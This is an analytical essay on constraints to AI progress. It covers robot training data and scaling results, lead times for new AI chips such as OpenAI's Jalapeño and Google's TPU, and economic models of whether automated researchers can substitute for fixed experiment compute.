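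Randomisation helps less here. A simulator can easily vary a towel's friction, but if it can't represent how cloth folds, no setting will come close to reality. In 2019, OpenAI used randomisation to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The hand completed the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. OpenAI wound down its robotics team in 2020, and OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later cited limited robot data as one reason (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

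### Does more data help?

In 2023, 21 institutions pooled over a million recorded attempts from 22 kinds of robot into the Open X-Embodiment dataset, partly in the hope of repeating ImageNet's effect. A model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that laboratories with small datasets had developed for their own robots. The same model did not help where a laboratory already had a lot of data, and only a much larger model benefited from the pooled data there.

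The variety of robot data seems to matter more than the volume. Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). Performance in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Narrow skills needed surprisingly little data. In one afternoon, four people collected enough for about 90% success in unfamiliar rooms on two tasks, including pouring water.

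Companies have tested broader models, and they reported the figures in this paragraph and the next themselves. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. Its 2025 model, π0.5, used only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks, along with data from other robots and the web. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the start-up Generalist in November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of data and a power law for the error in predicting the next movement, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the amount of data. If α were 0.1, ten times the data would cut the error by about 21%. Models with 1 billion weights stopped improving early, while those with 7 billion continued, so data was useful only with enough compute.

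The next version, GEN-1, had half a million hours of data. On a few tasks, such as folding boxes, Generalist reports average success rates of 19% without pre-training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1, which was adapted to each task with about an hour of robot data. The data had less than doubled between the two models, and GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning and other new methods, so data alone probably doesn't explain why failures fell from 36% to 1%. Generalist also chose the tasks. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, although Generalist's robot folded 200 boxes in a row.

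*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, varying the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data, network and number of training steps the same. Success on four real tasks rose with every increase in video. Each version had only 80 trials, so any one success rate could be off by five or six percentage points, but the overall trend is hard to attribute to anything except data.

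*EgoScale* (2026) used still more human video, 20,854 hours. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that EgoScale's average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The method also needed about 50 hours of human recordings arranged to match the robot and 4 hours of recordings from the robot itself.

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a useful robot. Xiaomi pre-trained a model on 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that prediction error fell steadily with more data and larger models. But the paper's benchmark success rates ranged from about 4% to 24%, compared with 0.2% to 7% for the previous model.

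### How large is the 100,000-year gap?

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data. He writes that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

The size of the gap depends on how one converts text into hours. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour. Reading 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train its language model Llama 3, would take 86,000 years, close to Goldberg's figure. But human reading speed has no obvious connection to how much a network learns from an hour of movement.

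One could instead count motor commands. Two arms with seven joints each, at 50 commands a second per joint, produce about 2.5 million numbers an hour. This overstates the information, since successive commands are almost identical. Counting one decision per second gives 3,600 an hour, which is probably too low.

| One hour of robot data counts as | Hours to match GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Hours to match 15 trillion tokens |
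|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens (every command) | 120,000 | 6 million |
| 20,000 tokens (reading speed) | 15 million | 750 million |
| 3,600 tokens (one decision a second) | 83 million | 4.2 billion |

NVIDIA's million hours are thus worth eight times GPT-3's training text, one fifteenth of it, or about 1% of it.

The 100,000 years come to 876 million hours of recording, which 440,000 people working full-time could complete in a year. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $90 billion, a huge sum but less than five times OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026. Collection has also sped up. By November 2025, Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week, more than the whole dataset in Goldberg's comparison.

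Scaling results offer a way to avoid the conversion. EgoScale's completion score rose by about 0.32 for each tenfold increase in data, so reaching 0.95 would take around 120,000 hours if the trend continued. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found a similar pattern on a simulated benchmark, where success in unfamiliar scenes rose from 25.2% with 100 hours of human video to 58.1% with 10,000, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 95% would take about 1.7 million hours. Both estimates are optimistic, because gains usually shrink as scores approach 100%, and both apply only to the tasks tested. A robot that could do any household job might need far more data. Still, the results suggest that researchers can make a lot of progress with much less than 876 million hours.

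### Engineering, scale or new methods?

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually win. To get the data, he wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry, in modules that engineers can test and replace separately. Robots built this way could become reliable enough to sell, and would then collect data while they work. He cites Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines. The sorting machines gave Ambi data for a different job, stacking packages.

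This is a sensible way to pay for data, but 22 years of package-sorting data contain little about folding laundry, and Lin's results suggest that adding similar data soon stops helping. Goldberg also underestimated human video. He wrote in August 2025 that nobody expected a way to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Developers partly avoided the problem by putting trackers on people, and six months after he wrote this, EgoScale improved the performance of real robots using estimated hand positions. The data shortage eased because researchers found a way to use recordings that didn't come from robots, but this idea needed thousands of hours of recordings to work.

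Robot researcher Kyle Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor" in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, but he doesn't think imitation is enough, because policies trained this way remain unreliable and people can't correct them by hand for every new task. He expects developers to recreate real scenes in a conventional simulator and use reinforcement learning there. Physical Intelligence has some evidence that learning from experience helps, though on physical robots rather than in simulation. It reported in November 2025 that practice and corrections more than doubled the rate at which its π\*0.6 model completed some of its hardest tasks.

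Other researchers favour world models, networks that predict what a camera will see next and can learn from video without recorded commands. *Praxis-1*, from Runway, a company known for video generation, adapts such a model to control robots. World models change which data are useful, but Open-HumanWAM, which also predicts future video, still improved with more hours of data. Shao reports that OpenAI began 2026 expecting to build its robotics work on its video model Sora. It changed course when it found that its general-purpose models could control robots directly, and by November it had disbanded its separate robotics team.

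An agent running GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, unexpectedly outperformed specialised robot models in an NVIDIA study. It succeeded in 74.8% of simulated manipulation tasks, against 51.0% for the specialised models (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and its successor, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

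These results suggest that general knowledge can replace much of the robot data that specialised models need. But Vedder writes that Astra's pre-training included teleoperation and video of people at work, so the results don't show that robot data is unnecessary. General models are also better at choosing a movement than at carrying it out. The company Galbot found in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra could pick the right target but struggled to coordinate a hand's fingers. A 30-second walk also took almost three hours, because it needed 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, and Galbot had to pause the simulated physics while Astra worked out each move.

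## How long does hardware for a new idea take to arrive?

A company short of robot data can hire people to record more within weeks. New chips take much longer, and the wait depends on what is missing. From the decision to build until usable hardware is available in quantity, a new design for an existing factory usually takes two to three years, a new factory takes about three to five, and a new physical technology can take decades.

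### From a plan to a working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides making a chip into thirteen stages, many of which overlap. Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed, is a useful example because many of its dates are public. It is for inference, which means running trained models for users.

Engineers begin with the architecture, deciding what the chip should do well, how large its parts will be and how data will move between them. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI started hiring a team in mid-2024 and reached tape-out, when a company sends the finished design to the factory, about 16 months later, in November 2025. OpenAI (2026) gives a shorter figure, nine months from initial design to tape-out. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that the nine months began with the first RTL, the code that specifies how data move through the chip's circuits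 at each tick of its clock. The nine months therefore leave out about seven months of hiring and planning.

Most of the work between the first RTL and tape-out goes into finding mistakes. Engineers run the design in simulation on millions of random inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For some parts, they prove mathematically that no input can cause an error. Wong and colleagues write that this verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort. Engineers put in this effort because a mistake in the circuits may require a new set of masks, the stencil-like plates a factory uses to print them. A new set costs tens of millions of dollars and delays volume production by months.

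Fabrication takes three to four months and involves thousands of steps. The processor then has to be packaged with its memory. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had spent three months working with Jalapeño's first chips, so the chips seem to have arrived around May, six months after tape-out.

The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. By August, a second version of the Jalapeño chip was in the factory, and it should do about 25% more work per watt. Programmers can start earlier, on emulators that imitate the unfinished chip, and then continue on the first samples. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the team got three unplanned models running fast within two months.

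OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year. Jalapeño would then enter use about two and a half years after the first hiring and be available in large numbers after about three and a half. This stage also takes time for an experienced company such as NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reported in August 2025 that NVIDIA's Rubin chips were in the factory, and the first systems were only starting to reach customers a year later. Data centres also need power, and Shan and colleagues write that grid connections often take longer than the hardware.

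| Stage | Jalapeño | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, planning and architecture | About 7 months | |
| Detailed design and verification | 9 months | |
| Fabrication and packaging | About 6 months | 3–4 months for fabrication alone |
| Testing and correction | At least 3 months, with a second version | 22 days for Google's first TPU |
| Software for further models | 2 months for three models | Overlaps with other stages |
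| Volume production | During 2027 | About a year from factory to first shipments for Rubin |

In 2020, Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. In 2026, Wong and colleagues described spending hundreds of millions on a single large design. The two figures may not cover the same kind of chip, but costs have grown for the largest ones. Wong and colleagues also report that chip complexity rises by roughly 50% a year, while designers' productivity rises by only about 20%. At those rates, the work per chip grows by 25% a year (1.5/1.2 = 1.25) and triples in five years. Companies have had to hire more engineers or automate more of the work to keep to the same schedule.

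### Google's first TPU took 15 months, after a seven-year wait

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe how Google built its first chip for neural networks. Google had discussed special hardware since 2006, but few of its programs could use it, and its data centres had enough spare capacity to run those few almost for free. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. The project began in late 2013, according to slides by Jouppi, and the chip was running in Google's data centres 15 months later.

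Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, write that a chip like this usually takes several years to develop. Google's team saved time by keeping the design simple. The TPU only ran networks that had already been trained, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for the training. It plugged into existing servers, which sent it instructions one by one, and control circuits took up only 2% of its area. Google also used an older, 28-nanometre manufacturing process, although Intel was already making server processors at 22. The team was also lucky that the first chips needed no corrections. The Register (2016) reports that the chips went from testing to production use within 22 days.

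On average, the TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and CPUs in the same data centres. But keeping the chip simple meant using slow memory, which limited the speed of four of six typical networks. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that the memory then used on GPUs would have tripled the speed the chip achieved.

The TPU's central idea, the systolic array, was much older than the project. A systolic array is a grid of simple multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch each number once and use it in many multiplications. According to Jouppi's slides, researchers proposed such arrays in the 1970s, and computer designers had largely forgotten them. Google could probably have built a similar chip years earlier, at least with a coarser manufacturing process, but between 2006 and 2013 it did not have enough work for one.

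### From the transformer to transformer chips

The transformer paper appeared in June 2017. Almost five years later, in March 2022, NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, a GPU with a "Transformer Engine". SiliconANGLE's *First systems powered by Nvidia's powerful new H100 GPUs* (2022) reported that the first systems would go on sale that October, five years and four months after the paper.

Transformers did not have to wait for new hardware. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper by Google's engineers, reports that they made up more than 20% of the work on Google's third-generation TPUs within two years of the paper that introduced them, because they consist mostly of matrix products, which those chips already did well. Even the Transformer Engine isn't very specific to transformers. It switches between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers to speed up matrix products, which can help any network that tolerates the lower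 precision. An idea can therefore spread before it gets its own hardware if it suits existing chips. Otherwise, it has to attract investment with much weaker results.

Some start-ups have designed chips for a single architecture or even a single model. In June 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, seven years after the paper that introduced them. In February 2026 Taalas presented a chip with one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fixed in its circuits. It generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, far more than a GPU, because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory. But Meta had released the model 19 months earlier, in July 2024, and it was no longer competitive with the best models of its size.

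Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months by changing only a couple of the chip's layers. This would greatly shorten the wait for models that its base design can already handle, but it wouldn't help a new kind of network much, because the base design would have to change too.

### Guessing the workload

Chip designers have to guess what people will run years after design work begins. If development takes two years and, as Hooker reports, a chip has to stay in use for more than three to pay for itself, the guess has to hold for more than five. A team that started in early 2016 would have finished its chip in 2018 and needed customers until at least 2021. During that time, the transformer was introduced in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020.

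Chip designers' guesses about which models their hardware will run can quickly go wrong. In July 2016, simple fully connected networks made up 61% of the work on Google's TPUs, LSTMs 29% and convolutional networks 5%, yet Jouppi and colleagues noted that most chip designers were then trying to speed up convolutional networks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that transformers now account for 74% of the work on Google's training chips, and recurrent networks, including LSTMs, for less than 0.5%.

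The TPU survived these changes because all these networks rely on matrix products. Google kept the same basic plan for five generations of training chips and mainly added more matrix units and faster connections. Designing for an operation that successive kinds of network shared was a safe choice, and it leaves plenty of room for new ideas as long as they are built from matrix products.

Tight schedules strengthen this bias. Jouppi and colleagues wrote that they left out support for sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, only because adding it would have delayed the first TPU. As a result, the new chip greatly helped researchers who used dense networks but did nothing for those who worked on sparsity.

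Yazdanbakhsh argues that the problem has worsened because models now change every few months while hardware still takes years, and he wants chips that people can reprogram more thoroughly after manufacture. OpenAI also chose a flexible design. Reading a prompt mainly requires arithmetic and writing the answer mainly requires fast memory, so a company could build a separate chip for each. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI built one chip for both because the balance between the two had already shifted several times as models changed.

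### What makes the commitment less rigid

Programmable chips are the best protection against a wrong guess about which computations will matter. NVIDIA had made its graphics chips programmable for other uses years before AlexNet's developers needed them. In an article for Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a more cautious example, YouTube's video chip, which fixes in hardware only the steps that take a lot of computing and seldom change, and leaves the rest to software. This works well for video because its standards last for years. In machine learning it is harder to know which steps will last, although matrix multiplication has been a good choice so far.

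A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, so they can try an unusual design without paying for masks or waiting for a factory. Hooker notes that even simple algorithms are painful to program on one. An FPGA is also slower than a chip made for the same task, so it is better suited to testing whether a design works than to showing that it outperforms the alternatives.

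Emulators and software simulators have a similar limit. OpenAI's simulator predicted Jalapeño's speed to within 5%, so designers can learn a good deal about a chip's speed before it is built. But an emulator typically runs about a thousand times slower than the finished chip, so a training run that takes a month on the chip would take over 80 years on the emulator. If an idea's advantage appears only at large scale, the people who would pay for the chip can't see that advantage in advance.

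It is often quicker to change the idea than the hardware, as Danieli and colleagues did with recurrent networks.

### New factories and scarce memory

A chip designed for an existing manufacturing process can be made in a factory that is already running, if it has room. Otherwise, someone has to build a new factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about three years, but it makes older and simpler kinds of chip. Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for a factory in 2017, and the most advanced ones now cost much more. Few companies would spend that on an untested idea, so unusual chips have to be made in the same factories as successful ones.

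They also have to compete for memory. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. In 2026 memory of all kinds was scarce because AI data centres were taking much of the supply. Wong and colleagues advise designers to talk to suppliers about memory and packaging while they are still planning a chip. A start-up with a small order and no proven product is in a weak position to do that. A good design could therefore be ready and still not reach customers in quantity, though one that needs little external memory, such as the Taalas chip, would be less affected.

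### New physical technologies

The longest waits are for new ways of making or operating circuits. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) prints finer patterns than the previous method because it uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. Researchers in Japan produced the first images with EUV in the mid-1980s. The Dutch company ASML delivered prototype machines in 2006, and chip makers began using EUV for large-scale production around 2018 and 2019. Development took more than thirty years because air and glass absorb such light, and engineers had to build very precise mirrors, work in a vacuum and find a way to make the light bright enough. Hooker gives a range of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials, which looks optimistic compared with EUV.

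Three alternatives to today's accelerators differ in how much new physics they need.

- Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons, which send brief pulses and are otherwise mostly quiet. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has 1,152 such chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Intel makes them with an ordinary digital process, so manufacturing isn't the obstacle. Researchers still lack a training method for such networks that competes with backpropagation on large language tasks.
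- Analogue chips store weights as electrical conductances. The current through each element is the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up, so the circuit computes a matrix product where the weights are stored. This avoids much of the traffic to memory. But noise makes the results less exact, some designs need new memory materials, and converting between analogue and digital signals uses up part of the savings.
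- Optical chips use light for the multiplication. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described one that ran the vision network ResNet and the language model BERT with nearly the accuracy of digital chips. These were far smaller than current language models.

Neuromorphic, analogue and optical computing had not replaced digital arithmetic in the leading AI accelerators by 2026, including TPUs, Rubin and Jalapeño. Light has made more progress in carrying data between chips, and NVIDIA's Rubin platform includes a photonic processor to do this. This doesn't change the arithmetic, so customers can adopt it without changing their models. Hooker predicted in 2020 that the main difficulty for such hardware would be getting funding without an immediate market, and this still seems right for neuromorphic chips. For analogue and optical computing, the technical problems are probably at least as important.

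### The dispute over AlphaChip

Hooker also hoped that reinforcement learning would make chips cheaper to design. She cited an early version of the work that Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, and that Google later called AlphaChip. Their agent places large blocks, mostly memory, on a chip one at a time and gets a reward for short wires and little congestion. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months. Google says it has used the method for several generations of TPUs.

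In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, including Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better. The chip design expert Igor Markov also criticised the original comparisons and pointed out that the method used starting positions from commercial software. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the agent on earlier chips, used far less compute and stopped training too early.

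Both sides could be partly right. An agent that has practised on many earlier TPU designs may be useful to Google even if a version without that practice loses to older software. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is decent evidence that its engineers find it helpful, but doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative given the same compute. The dispute also matters less for lead times than it might seem, because placing blocks is only one part of physical design, and speeding it up doesn't shorten verification or fabrication.

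### What AI did for Jalapeño

More recent systems work on other parts of the design. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, proposed removing unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication, and engineers adopted the change for an upcoming chip. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that all three main suppliers of chip-design software now offer agents that work unsupervised for long periods. Synopsys says its verification agent reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster. That figure is a vendor's best case, but verification is the right place to look for large savings because it takes so much of the design effort.

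Jalapeño offers a check on how much time AI saves on a real project. OpenAI says the chip took nine months, possibly the fastest development cycle for any advanced chip of this type. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* compares this with a usual 18 to 24 months. But TechTime's range includes the architecture stage, and with that stage included Jalapeño took 16 months, which is the fairer figure to compare. The saving is then between two and eight months, and AI accounts for only part of it, because OpenAI also had plenty of money and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon.

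*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) recounts an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a more modest role for the AI. Engineers gave the model components they had already optimised, and it found further improvements that saved chip area and took weeks off the schedule. Shan and colleagues put the area savings at 8% for one type of arithmetic unit and 10% for the matrix engine.

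AI may have made more difference to the software. OpenAI's models wrote programs for parts of one language model that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' versions. If this works for other chips, researchers would no longer have to wait years for hand-tuned software before using new hardware, and one of the main causes of the software lottery would weaken. So far the evidence comes from transformers, whose operations programmers already know well. A company with good models also has an advantage in writing this software over a university group with an unusual chip.

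Even with better software, Jalapeño is not a training chip. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI still depends heavily on NVIDIA and others to train new models.

Automated design can't shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory. It also can't replace reliability tests that run real chips under heat and stress, build a factory, or supply memory that other companies have already bought. AI might save time indirectly by getting the first version of a chip right, which avoids a second manufacturing run.

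### A timeline for an idea that needs a chip

Suppose researchers publish a new kind of network in January 2027. It runs so badly on GPUs that nobody can train a large version without a new chip. An existing factory can make the chip without new materials. The table estimates the wait in months for a fast project and an ordinary one. The first and last rows are rough assumptions, and the rest are based on the cases above.

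| Stage | Fast | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale tests and raising money | 6 | 12 |
| Architecture, design and verification | 16 | 24 |
| Fabrication and packaging | 6 | 6 |
| Testing, with a corrected version in the ordinary case | 3 | 9 |
| Growth to volume production | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 37 | 63 |

The researchers would have chips in quantity in February 2030 in the fast case and April 2032 in the ordinary one. Jalapeño matches the fast column up to tape-out and is closer to the ordinary one afterwards. A chip as simple as the first TPU could be ready sooner, but it would have to be good enough at training, which the first TPU was not designed for. Needing a new factory could add several years to the wait, and needing a new material could add a decade or more.

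AI could shorten this somewhat. If verification takes 70% of the nine months between the first RTL and tape-out, and an agent makes it 50 times faster, those nine months shrink to less than three. The fast total then falls from 37 months to about 31. If architecture, design and verification took no time, the total would still be 21 months.

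## Can more research labour make up for fixed compute?

Automated researchers are AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help. New chips take years to arrive, so these systems will work mostly on hardware that already exists or is on order. If a developer could run a hundred times as many automated researchers but had no more compute for experiments, how much faster research would go would depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

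### A formula for labour and compute

A production function gives the output that a firm gets from given amounts of its inputs. For AI research, let K stand for experiment compute, the compute a developer spends on testing ideas, and L for research labour. Economists often combine them as

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is the effective amount of research and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily compute (K) and research labour (L) can replace each other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), and at σ = 0 F is the smaller of K and L.

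With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, the effect of raising labour from 1 to 100 depends on σ. If σ is 2 (ρ = ½), F rises from 1 to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1), F rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), just under 2. The table gives F for these and other cases.

| Elasticity | Labour cut to 0.1 | Labour at 10 | Labour at 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
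| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a laboratory with an elasticity of substitution of 2, researchers replace computing with thought. They might derive on paper what others would test, or identify the one run in ten that settles a question. At an elasticity of 1, each tenfold increase in staff roughly triples the research done, without limit. At 0.5, better planning helps a little, but researchers soon spend most of their time waiting for chips. At 0, every idea needs a test of a fixed size, so an extra researcher only makes the wait for chips longer.

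If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, there is a limit to what adding labour can achieve with fixed compute, but that limit may be high. At an elasticity of 0.8, the limit is 16 years of today's research effort in one year.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI developers buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a firm that can easily replace people with compute will respond by buying much more compute per employee. More exactly, if pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its compute per employee by σ%. Whitfill and Wu looked for this response in 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

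Two versions of the formula gave opposite results. When K was the raw amount of research compute, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. The second version defined K as the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models, and σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case in which extra labour achieves nothing.

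The answers differ because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment at a tenth of that run's scale costs twice as much as before. Developers bought many more FLOP per employee as the price fell, which is consistent with compute replacing people. But they also kept paying for near-frontier experiments as the price of these rose faster than wages, which would make sense if researchers need those experiments.

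The data are too weak to decide between these versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate based on it "could be badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, so the near-zero estimate mostly reflects how headcount moved with prices. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A ratio that changed over time would distort both results, though an error of the same size at every firm in every year would not.

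Headcounts also included staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and similar sources. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave similar elasticities of 2.30 and −0.01. But calculating compute prices another way lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89. In principle, that makes labour and compute complements rather than substitutes, but with equal weights the ceiling on output would be over 270 times its starting level, too high to matter much in practice.

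### Returns to research

The elasticity describes what more labour achieves at a given moment. Over time, research also gets harder, because people tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists often describe this with the equation

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the quality of the software, E is research effort and c is a constant. A higher λ means that extra effort speeds up progress more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

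If automated researchers do all the work, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. This acceleration could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend below 1. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of A would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next would take 76% as long. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about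 17 months.

That calculation probably overstates the speed of progress on fixed hardware. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The 1.40 estimate may well include the effect of compute, which grew along with the workforce. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high.

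The threshold of 1 also assumes that progress doesn't need more experiment compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it applies only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour has to exceed 1. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which that weight is 0.55, so r would have to exceed 1.8. Only the highest of the three estimates does. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require research to speed up as software improves, even if effort didn't grow. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any automation. A large but temporary speed-up would still be possible.

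People still do much of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much a better model would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than an Anthropic model from February 2025, and Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point has been increasing.

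Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work a chip does on research tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, while if only efficiency improves, progress has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both have to exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion. After allowing for uncertainty in the data, both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even in those 49%.

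### Do useful experiments have to be large?

If researchers can learn what they need from runs at a thousandth of frontier scale, the same chips can carry out a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant factor like this doesn't change the elasticity. But the factor could grow, because automated researchers might get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Developers already use scaling laws for such predictions, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve them.

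Researchers can also choose their experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The possible gain is limited, though. If one experiment in twenty teaches researchers something useful, choosing perfectly helps as much as having twenty times the compute, and any further progress requires more experiments.

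More efficient inference helps because automated researchers and experiments compete for the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If a day of a researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, that would be enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. On fixed hardware, that compute has to come from other uses. More efficient inference would free some of it, but if automated researchers used a fifth of the chips, even cutting their compute use to zero would give experiments only 25% more compute.

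More efficient training helps less than one might expect. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality also reduces the compute needed for experiments. But the developer will probably use the method to train a better model with the same compute as before, and a test at a tenth of frontier scale will still take a tenth of that amount.

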